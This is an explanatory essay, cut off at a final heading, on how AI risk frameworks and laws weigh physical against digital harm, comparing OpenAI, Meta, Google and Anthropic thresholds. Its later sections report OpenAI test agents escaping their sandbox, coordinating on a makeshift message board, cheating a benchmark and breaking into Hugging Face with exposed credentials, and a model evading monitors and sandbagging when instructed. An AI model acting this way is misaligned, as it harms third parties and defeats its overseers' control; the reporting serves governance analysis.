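# Whether AI risk frameworks should distinguish physical from purely digital influence

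## What risk frameworks count, and where a line between physical and digital can fall

AI risk frameworks are rules for deciding how dangerous an AI system may become before its developer, or a government, has to act. Companies write them for their own models, and legislators have begun to write similar rules into law. Both had a few very large dangers in mind, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Most of what AI systems do day to day is less tangible, such as writing, calculating, trading, recommending and running other software. Whether the frameworks give enough weight to less tangible harm depends on their wording, which varies a good deal.

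Here, digital influence means the effects an AI system has through software, data, money or messages, without itself moving anything physical. A physical effect is death, bodily injury or damage to tangible things, whatever channel caused it. The first term describes how a system acts and the second describes the result, so they are not opposites, and many events involve both.

### Three kinds of threshold

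The usual company document is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published rules for testing its most capable models and for the safeguards they need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had published theirs, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The frameworks keep changing, so any claim about what they leave out has to name a company and a version. METR's *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's at version 3.4, and version 3.0 dates only from February 2026.

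All of these documents use thresholds, which a company sets in advance so that nobody has to improvise them just before a launch. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes several types and finds that capability thresholds are the most widely used.

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers safeguards before any harm has happened. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model crosses the "High" line in biology and chemistry once it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. (That document is still current: OpenAI (2026) described it as the foundation of the company's approach when publishing a companion text on Californian and European law.)

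A harm threshold is the amount of death, injury or loss at which an outcome counts as severe or catastrophic. OpenAI counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

An incident trigger is a condition that requires someone to report an event that has already happened. Under California's *SB 53* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

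The harm threshold matters to the dispute about digital harm, though it is not prominent in the documents (OpenAI's is in a footnote), because developers work backwards from it to set capability thresholds. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from severe harm, traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause it, and then defines each critical capability level as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to do so. If a kind of harm is left out at the start, it gets no capability threshold, however good models become at causing it.

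In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose "risk thresholds", which are numerical limits on risk itself that combine likelihood with severity. A threshold might, for instance, cap the percentage-point increase in the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage. Older industries already set such limits. In American aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, and in the British nuclear industry a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. Nobody can yet estimate AI risks with similar confidence, so Koessler and colleagues advise companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and to rely on capability thresholds for decisions.

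The method gives physical harm no priority over financial harm. Koessler and colleagues name deaths, injuries and economic damage as possible scales of severity, and they also allow scales based on events, such as a successful cyberattack or the creation of a deepfake. If a threshold omits digital harm, the people who set it either chose to exclude it or found it too hard to measure.

### Channel, pathway and harm

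Separating physical from digital influence requires choosing which stage of the causal chain to classify. The first option is the channel, the means by which the system acts, such as text on a screen, an order to a stock exchange or a robot arm. The second is the pathway, the chain of events between that act and the harm, which may run through computers, machines or other people's decisions. The third is the harm itself, meaning what someone suffers as a result.

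Ransomware is malicious software that locks files until the victim pays. If it encrypts a hospital's records, staff cannot see scans or drug histories, surgeons postpone operations, and a patient may die because surgery came too late. This event would count as digital under a rule based on the channel but physical under one based on the harm. A rule based on the pathway could classify it either way, because the pathway starts in software and continues through human judgment and operating theatres, and the answer depends on which link the rule is meant to cover.

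Crossing channel with harm gives four cells, all of them ordinary enough:

| | Physical harm | No physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Digital channel** | Ransomware locks a hospital's records, surgery is late, and a patient dies | A forged payment instruction empties a company's account |
| **Physical channel** | A driverless car hits a pedestrian | A delivery robot breaks down in a shop's doorway, and the shop loses a day's sales |

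Both cells on the right contain what lawyers call pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to a thing. The robot in the doorway shows that a physical machine can also cause this kind of loss. The disagreement about AI frameworks is mostly about larger versions of the top right cell, which affect something the size of a payment system rather than one company's account.

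The table leaves out how a harm comes about, which can by itself determine whether the harm counts. Under SB 53, deaths and property losses count towards a catastrophic risk only if they come about in listed ways, such as help with a weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The law can therefore count one loss and exclude another of the same size and kind because they came about differently. This restriction excludes digital harm in some cases and physical harm in others, and it is easy to mistake for a preference between them.

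### Why the channel sorts so little

Everything a language model produces is digital, whether text, code or commands, and that includes a recipe for a nerve agent. A framework that exempted digital channels would therefore exempt help with biological weapons, which METR lists as one of the three most common threats in company policies, alongside cyberattack and the automation of AI research. A model can meet OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry by explaining things to people, without using any laboratory equipment.

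Even OpenAI's higher "Critical" threshold, which mentions equipment, doesn't clearly involve a physical channel. A model can reach it by completing the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention, once someone has connected it to the right tools. The model would still only send data, while laboratory machines would do the physical work. Whether the channel counts as physical depends on whether one treats those machines as part of the AI system.

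Google's framework also sets critical levels for three kinds of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings. A model would contribute to all three through digital output, so sorting by channel puts them in the same category. They differ in what happens after that output. A weapon causes deaths, a cyberattack may cause deaths or only financial losses, and manipulation works through what people choose to do.

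The main company frameworks do cover what AI does through software and messages, so the broad complaint that risk frameworks overlook this is wrong about them. A narrower complaint remains, about which harms count once they have happened and which ways of causing them count.

The usual legal definition of AI does not rank physical and digital influence. Under the European Union's AI Act, an AI system is one that infers how to generate outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), from the European Commission, give a robot arm as an example of a physical environment, and digital spaces, data flows and software ecosystems as examples of virtual ones. California's legislators used the same phrase in SB 53. It comes from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, whose member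 countries revised their own definition in 2023 and changed "real or virtual environments" to "physical or virtual environments". The change removed the suggestion that what happens in a virtual environment is not quite real.

The phrase only determines which systems count as AI. The European Commission notes that the vast majority of systems that fit the definition will face no requirements under the Act. The definition's equal treatment of physical and digital influence does not mean that the thresholds also treat them equally.

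### Grading agents by where they act

One published classification does give the physical environment extra weight, and gives reasons. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade AI agents, systems that pursue goals with limited outside control, on autonomy, efficacy, complexity of goals and generality. Efficacy is the one that matters here. It combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is for human life, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recognise three sorts of environment. A simulated one has controlled boundaries, and someone can often reset it. In a mediated one the agent affects the outside world only through people who read its output and act on it. In a physical one it handles tangible objects without a human in between. The grades run from E.0 to E.5:

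| Where the agent acts | Only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated environment | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated environment | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical environment | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

For agents that do more than observe, each step down or to the right adds one grade, so moving an agent from a simulation into the physical world raises its grade as much as increasing its impact from constrained to comprehensive. Only an agent in a physical environment can reach E.5. A system that worked entirely by advising people would stop at E.4, even if it came close to controlling what they did. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the same grade to a Waymo driverless car. They put ChatGPT-3.5 at E.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools at E.3.

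They give physical influence extra weight because changes in the physical world persist, may be impossible to reverse, and affect others. These are good reasons, but they can apply to digital changes too. Nobody can recall a leaked medical file, whereas a wrecked car can often be replaced within weeks. Physicality seems to stand in for permanence here, and is probably a decent proxy on average.

The scheme also has a gap. To show why efficacy matters, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions by itself. The second adviser needs no human intermediary, touches no tangible object, and trades in a live market, so it doesn't fit the mediated, physical, or simulated row. Claude with tools raises the same problem, and they classify its environment as primarily mediated, with some capacity to act more directly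 through computer operations.

According to the paper, the grades are rules of thumb for use before deployment, the weighting between environments may need adjusting, and speed, scale or reversibility could become separate dimensions. The grades rate what an agent might do, so the matrix could help set capability thresholds. It does not show that a physical loss, once it has happened, is worse than a digital loss of the same size.

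### Machines with a physical channel

With robots and vehicles the channel is plainly physical, and that helps decide which body of law applies. Europe's safety rules for machinery long predate its AI Act, and for a while the two overlapped. An AI component with a safety function in a machine could have faced both regimes, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. A 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus removed the overlap. Since it took effect on 27 July, the Machinery Regulation has been the primary framework for such components, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). AI in other regulated products, such as the safety components of vehicles, comes under the AI Act's high-risk duties from 2 August 2028, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

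Incident triggers for these machines look very different from those for language models. In the United States, the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of cars with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. A 2026 NHTSA notice sets a five-day deadline for the most severe crashes and a monthly one for lesser crashes. For cars that only assist a driver, physical events make a crash reportable. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* lists a death, a trip to hospital, a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or an air bag going off.

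Such triggers are easy to apply, but they have a drawback even where all the harm is physical. For driverless cars, a lesser crash needs a monthly report only if it does more than $1,000 of property damage and the car was the striking vehicle or the only one involved. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, objected that low-speed failures that reveal a systematic fault in detecting other vehicles will go unreported when they do little damage. The same sensor fault can dent a bumper or kill someone, so a regulator who waits for the damage learns of the fault late.

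That objection is about timing and evidence, and it would apply to software as well. The dispute over digital harm is instead about whether physical harm should count for more in a threshold just because it is physical. The dispute is clearest when two harms are equally large, fast and hard to undo, but only one involves death, injury or damage to tangible things.

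## How AI laboratories define severe harm

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its threshold for severe harm at either thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Pure economic loss counts even without property damage, so a failure of electronic payments that injured nobody would qualify if the losses were large enough. The definition also does not require the harm to arise from a single event.

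That threshold is very high, though, and other published thresholds require less financial damage relative to the number of deaths. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) quote the developer xAI's threshold of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The British government's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

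Dividing each threshold's financial loss by its number of deaths gives a rough idea of how each body weighs money against lives. xAI's figures come to $10 million per death. The lowest figures that fit the British wording give about £20 million, and the lowest that fit OpenAI's (2,000 people and $200 billion) give about $100 million. OpenAI's wording is loose, and 5,000 people would be an equally fair reading, which would lower its ratio to $40 million. None of these bodies presents its threshold as the monetary value of a life. Still, a financial loss must be several times larger under OpenAI's definition than under xAI's to be treated as equivalent to a given number of deaths, though this may only be a result of choosing round numbers.

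Some digital harm doesn't fit on either scale. If someone published a whole country's medical records, perhaps nobody would die, and the economic damage might be far below hundreds of billions of dollars. A company that wanted to count such a leak as severe would have to put a price on lost privacy or add a third scale.

### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI makes a capability a "tracked category" only if its risk meets five conditions, one of which is the size of the harm. It measures tracked capabilities at each major release and prepares safeguards for them. Suppose criminals use AI to run romance and investment scams, and take $300 billion from tens of millions of people over three years.

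| Test | What OpenAI requires | The $300 billion of scams |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Passes: models can write the messages, run the accounts and help move the money |
| Measurable | Tests of ability that closely track the potential for the harm | Doubtful: a laboratory can test how well a model deceives one person, but not easily how much criminals would take |
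| Severe | A plausible scenario that reaches the harm threshold | Passes, if the losses of all the victims are added together |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody could reach with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, by that actor or for that cost | Passes, if AI makes the scams much cheaper or more numerous |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately once the outcome occurs, or that is inevitable because no feasible measure can remedy it | Probably fails: the total builds up over years, and banks and police can respond |

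The last test, that a harm be sudden or irremediable, excludes more slow digital harm than any other test. A harm is irremediable when no feasible measure can undo it once it has begun. Harm fails the test only if it is both slow and repairable, as most fraud is. If a model quietly corrupted a country's land registry and every backup, the damage would qualify even if it took years to come to light, because it couldn't be repaired.

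Even then, the answer depends on whether the outcome is each victim's immediate loss or the $300 billion total, which takes three years to accumulate. OpenAI's wording allows either reading.

This test doesn't mention physical effects, and slow, repairable physical damage would fail it too. In practice, physical harm is probably slightly more likely to meet it, because death is final and a bank can often refund a payment. A scheme that killed people one at a time over several years would more plausibly count as irremediable than one that robbed them at the same pace.

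OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons suggests that the measurability test can exclude any kind of harm, including physical harm. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from the tracked list to "research categories", which it studies but does not regularly test against thresholds. It reasoned that much of the expertise is classified, that a builder faces physical barriers such as obtaining fissile material, and that nobody can fully study the matter outside a classified setting. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be of "substantially greater severity" than radiological ones.

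In the same revision OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework altogether, on the ground that it did not fit the criteria.

Three tracked categories remain, each with a "High" and a "Critical" capability threshold. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development.

Biological and chemical capability leads most directly to physical harm. In cybersecurity, OpenAI rates a model's capability High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI says a model at the Critical level could lead to attacks on military and industrial systems, which may well injure people, but also to attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which would not necessarily injure anyone.

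AI self-improvement, the remaining category, involves no physical step. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it lets OpenAI produce each new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's concern is that new capabilities would arrive faster than people could oversee them. OpenAI tracks this category because the acceleration could be impossible to remedy, although the harm is hard to predict.

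OpenAI also has a research category for autonomous replication and adaptation, which it defines as a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that "collectively" cause severe harm. Here, at least, OpenAI adds many small harms together. If it began tracking this ability, a series of thefts by self-copying software could count towards the threshold, even if no single theft was large.

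### Meta: slow harm excluded, scams included

OpenAI drew its tests partly from an earlier Meta document. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaces that document, uses four criteria: a risk must be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The plausibility criterion covers much of measurability, which is not a separate criterion, by requiring threat scenarios that Meta can simulate. The framework describes a catastrophic outcome as one with large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects, but gives no figure.

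Meta is unusually open about the fact that its criteria exclude some catastrophic harms, for example because they unfold gradually or because people can partly remedy them. It assigns these harms to other safety processes. By Meta's account, then, a harm as large as those the framework covers can fall outside it because it develops slowly.

Meta's list of outcomes is broader than those criteria suggest. All three of its cybersecurity outcomes involve either large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss". In one, the loss comes from long-running fraud, extortion and scams against individuals or organisations. Meta's examples include "pig butchering", in which a swindler spends weeks or months winning a victim's trust before taking their money. Meta imagines software managing tens of thousands of false accounts and laundering the proceeds.

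That is very close to the $300 billion case above. The harm is digital, purely financial, spread over many victims, slow to add up, and partly reversible. Either Meta treats each victim's loss as immediate, or it doesn't apply the speed criterion strictly. Either way, two companies with nearly the same test have reached different results, so the phrase "instantaneous or irremediable" is more open to interpretation than it seems.

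Meta's new version also lowers the standard for how much a model must contribute. Under the previous framework, as METR quotes it, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. A model now reaches Meta's high threshold if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to one. The change matters for fraud because criminals can commit it without AI, so a model would rarely "uniquely enable" it.

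The new version also adds loss of control as a risk area, which Meta presented as a broadening of the risks it evaluates. For this area, the company assesses whether people can still understand a model before deployment and oversee it afterwards, rather than trying to list the final harms, many of which it considers unforeseeable. Under the framework, a failure of either counts as a catastrophic outcome, even if nobody has yet suffered injury or loss.

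### Google: speed affects the safeguards

Google sets its critical capability levels where a model could add expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. It gives no number of deaths or dollars, and the glossary it added in version 3.1 (April 2026) defines neither "severe" nor "significant", the word Google uses for the tier below. Severe harm could therefore include financial and political harm, but outsiders can't check whether Google has set the levels correctly.

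Google considers speed at a later stage than OpenAI and Meta do. It sets a critical level, labelled exploratory, for harmful manipulation, even though it expects the harm to unfold relatively slowly. Speed then helps determine how strongly developers should protect a model against theft. Google rates this protection on a scale from RAND, a research organisation, with higher levels for protection against more capable thieves. Google's own "level 2+" adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

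| Capability | Recommended security | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Defences against some weapons are hard to build, but the people whom a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Cyberattack | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defence and social adaptation make costlier protection hard to justify |
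| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | Harm moves more slowly, and social defences can work |
| Accelerating AI research | 3 | A thief could progress to still more powerful models and other critical capabilities |
| Automating AI research | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could reach far greater capabilities in a short time |

The recommended security levels do not correspond to physical effect. Lethal weapons get the same level as hacking and manipulation, and the highest level goes to a capability that consists entirely of research and software.

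Google's lower tier covers risks less evenly. In version 3.1 of its framework, the company introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. It set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and one for models that could evade basic oversight and undermine human control. It set none for cyberattack or manipulation, though it may add more. A model that could help with a moderately harmful chemical attack therefore has to go through Google's process for assessing and reducing risk, while one that could help with a moderately harmful cyberattack does not. Among the main developers' definitions and thresholds, this is the clearest case of weapons getting closer attention than a digital threat of similar size.

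### Anthropic: a broad definition and a short list

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the worst harm that advanced AI could cause, such as a threat to humanity's existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The definition has no numerical threshold, and Anthropic covers the thresholds in laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. A long breakdown of the world's banking system might well meet this definition even if it caused no physical damage.

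The capability thresholds are narrower. In version 3.4, of July 2026, Anthropic lists four:

- help for people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons;
- the ability to stand in for the rare experts whom a group would need to develop new ones, with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse;
- AI systems with enough access and independence that they could carry out sabotage and make a later global catastrophe much more likely;
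- the automation or dramatic acceleration of research in fields such as weapons, energy, robotics and AI itself.

The sabotage threshold is about digital influence. Anthropic's near-term concern is that an AI system inside an AI company could, without first having any physical effect, tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

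Anthropic's policy has no separate row for cyberattacks, fraud, market disruption or manipulation. METR's December 2025 comparison still listed cyber operations among the threats that version 2.2 covered. Anthropic must discuss at least the four listed threats in its regular risk reports and explain how it chose them. It can also include cyberattacks, but the policy doesn't require it to.

Anthropic's thresholds also bind the company less than they once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed in the first version to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't follow unilaterally. Adding a row for financial catastrophe would therefore constrain the company less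 than it would have in 2023.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's cybersecurity category is the best example of a capability threshold in use, because a model has reached the category's highest level. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. It was the first model the company had put at that level.

A model qualifies if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers don't yet know about, of every level of severity and in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Neither condition refers to deaths, financial losses or an actual victim.

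OpenAI's evidence came from benchmarks and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. That score was suspect because details of the flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built another version from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

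The expert-led assessments were closer to a real attack. Against a well-defended browser, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The attack only required the user to open a web page. In a well-defended operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI reported that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. It had also paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks in response to the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions of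 Astra for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. OpenAI based Astra's rating on what the model could do in tests, not on the break-in.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied Astra's broad release on 3 September. Ordinary users got a version that refuses more requests for help with hacking. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to persuade a model to break its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to widen access for defenders later. Inside the company, OpenAI isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies and monitored everything it did, including its written reasoning.

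OpenAI disclosed a weakness in that monitoring. When researchers instructed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on tests and sometimes complete sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI nonetheless judged the safeguards sufficient for release, a judgement its framework assigns to its own leadership. In 2025, the company expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Its September accounts of Astra use the 2025 conditions almost word for word and mention no newer version.

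The Astra case is strong evidence against the criticism that frameworks apply only once there is physical harm. OpenAI delayed and restricted its most capable product because of what it could do to software, before anyone had used it to cause a loss. But OpenAI's framework covers only the abilities it lists, so a model equally good at persuading people to hand over their savings would not have reached any of its thresholds unless it could also hack, build weapons or improve AI.

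### Why the lists are short

The Frontier Model Forum's report gives the industry's shared reasons for keeping the lists short. It finds frontier frameworks most useful for risks with four features:

- the model adds danger beyond what existing tools already allow;
- the impact could be severe and large in scale, which for economic damage means tens of billions of dollars;
- there is a credible path to extreme harm, even if an unlikely one;
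- the impact could be instantaneous or irreversible.

The economic figure is about a tenth of OpenAI's, and the Forum notes that developers have no standard number. Economic damage alone can also qualify, since one of the Forum's examples of a potential catastrophe is a cyberattack that causes a financial market crash.

The Forum insists on speed or irreversibility because, it argues, companies can't manage fast or irreversible harms in the usual way, by watching what goes wrong and correcting it. If damage arrives without warning or can't be undone, a company needs to set limits in advance and may have to withhold a product that hasn't yet hurt anyone. A slower harm leaves time to notice and respond.

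This is a good argument, and it applies whether or not the harm is physical. But it assumes that someone is watching the slow harm and can stop it. Otherwise, even harm that is repairable in principle can go unrepaired for years. Fraud victims often stay silent, and when they complain, few could tell whether an AI system wrote the messages. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, can't take the model back once the losses become clear.

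The Forum also argues that governments around the world broadly recognise extreme risks such as weapons of mass destruction, whereas views of other AI risks may vary between cultures. This is a fair reason to leave out offensive speech, for example, but a weaker reason to leave out theft and bank failures, which governments everywhere try to prevent.

Companies add that they handle less severe risks by other means. OpenAI wants the most severe risks to get attention "commensurate with their magnitude" and handles lesser ones elsewhere in its safety work. Anthropic wants to keep its risk framework focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and points to its usage policy and research on societal impacts for other risks. Meta makes a similar division. But a usage policy forbids certain conduct by customers and doesn't set a threshold at which a model is too capable to release. Meta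 says its final deployment decisions "may also consider" factors outside its framework, which leaves Meta to decide whether to consider them.

The condition that a model must add new danger creates another problem for diffuse harm, which the Forum calls "risk creep". Many models each add a little danger, no single addition crosses a threshold, and the total grows. OpenAI, Meta and Google partly avoid this problem when they decide what to track, because their baseline is a world without frontier or generative AI. The problem returns when they decide how much protection a model needs. Google, for instance, considers whether other companies' public models already offer the same ability with weaker safeguards. Fraud is prone to risk creep because a criminal can switch between a dozen adequate models, and no one developer's release makes much difference.

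### What outside reviewers find missing

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. They graded companies' written commitments, so a company with good unwritten practices could score badly.

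Stelling and colleagues' main complaint about scope was that companies don't explain their omissions. Most of the twelve cover between two and four kinds of risk, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a developer whose framework SaferAI itself had helped to write, scored above 10% for giving reasons for leaving others out. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria, but Stelling and colleagues found that neither showed which criterion an excluded risk had failed. This criticism is fair for persuasion, where OpenAI didn't say which criterion applied, but less fair for nuclear weapons, where it gave its reasons at some length. Meta's new framework partly addresses the complaint by listing gradual and partly remediable harm as examples of what it leaves out.

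The review scored almost every company close to zero on searching for kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed. For digital harm, this search may matter more than any of the five tests, because financial and social systems change quickly. A company that starts from a fixed list of weapons, hacking and loss of control may never apply any of the tests to a new kind of financial loss.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, covers a broader range of risks. It has chapters on scams and other AI-assisted crime, manipulation, effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy, as well as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Even so, it is limited to risks at the frontier of AI and has dropped bias, privacy and copyright.

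They also partly support the companies' caution. They find that harm from scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual imagery made without consent is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is are still limited. Without such data, it is hard to estimate whether AI-assisted fraud costs closer to $1 billion or $100 billion a year, let alone set a capability threshold for it.

Fortune (2025) reported that AI safety and security experts were split on OpenAI's 2025 revision. Some praised its clearer risk categories and its attention to threats such as autonomous replication, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voiced concerns.

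The frameworks from NVIDIA and Cohere list a wider range of harms. According to METR, NVIDIA's includes persuasion and manipulation as well as unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's covers malicious software, child sexual exploitation and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. Neither framework requires a physical effect, and much of this harm is the slow, scattered kind that OpenAI's tests tend to exclude. Stelling and colleagues still gave both companies low scores, 16% for NVIDIA and 8% for Cohere, the lowest of the twelve.

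## California's AI law and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra on tests alone, but an incident trigger applies only after something has gone wrong. California's SB 53, the first law of its kind in the United States, has had such a trigger in force since 1 January 2026. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They copied private data but injured nobody. OpenAI had no duty to tell the state, according to *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a report by San Francisco's public broadcaster, KQED.

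### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking so it could measure their full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, and could install software only through an internal service. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer safeguards than the version OpenAI sells.

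The trouble began two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on the software service asking other agents for a missing file, according to OpenAI's technical report. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an unplanned message board. By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. On 4 July, the service failed under the agents' heavy use. OpenAI then found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. The company shut it down, repaired it, and resumed testing on 7 July.

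By the next day agents were on the internet again, through a flaw that the service's maker hadn't known about. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials, which were already exposed in a public dataset, and shared them with the other agents. Over the next three days agents ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, collected internal passwords and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access in several parts of the network.

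METR investigated the episode with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. It counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that joined the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That scope excluded the missed warnings of May and June.

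Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI tools that sort through security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a log of more than 17,000 events and said the company had reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents had carried out the attack. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data. OpenAI didn't link the intrusion to its own systems until 20 July, after a separate alert led it to agents that had seized control of one of its research clusters. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

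The known damage is modest. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), but found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. OpenAI (2026), in an update to its first disclosure, reported that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. This work is expensive, but its cost is far below SB 53's threshold of $1 billion and further still below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's own definition of severe harm.

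The damage was small partly because the agents were only trying to pass a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the expected answer by cheating, but they kept going because they had read that the grader also checked how an agent found its answer. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack didn't raise their scores. Agents with the same access and a more destructive task could probably have altered or deleted what these agents only copied.

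The size of the loss at Hugging Face is a poor guide to how serious the failure was, as with the minor driverless-car crashes that worried AAMVA. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot." It had software for monitoring its models' written reasoning but hadn't run it on these tests. OpenAI said the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In response, it now requires staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

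OpenAI also based a test on the incident, with decoy systems that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of trials, and that Astra never did.

### What SB 53 counts

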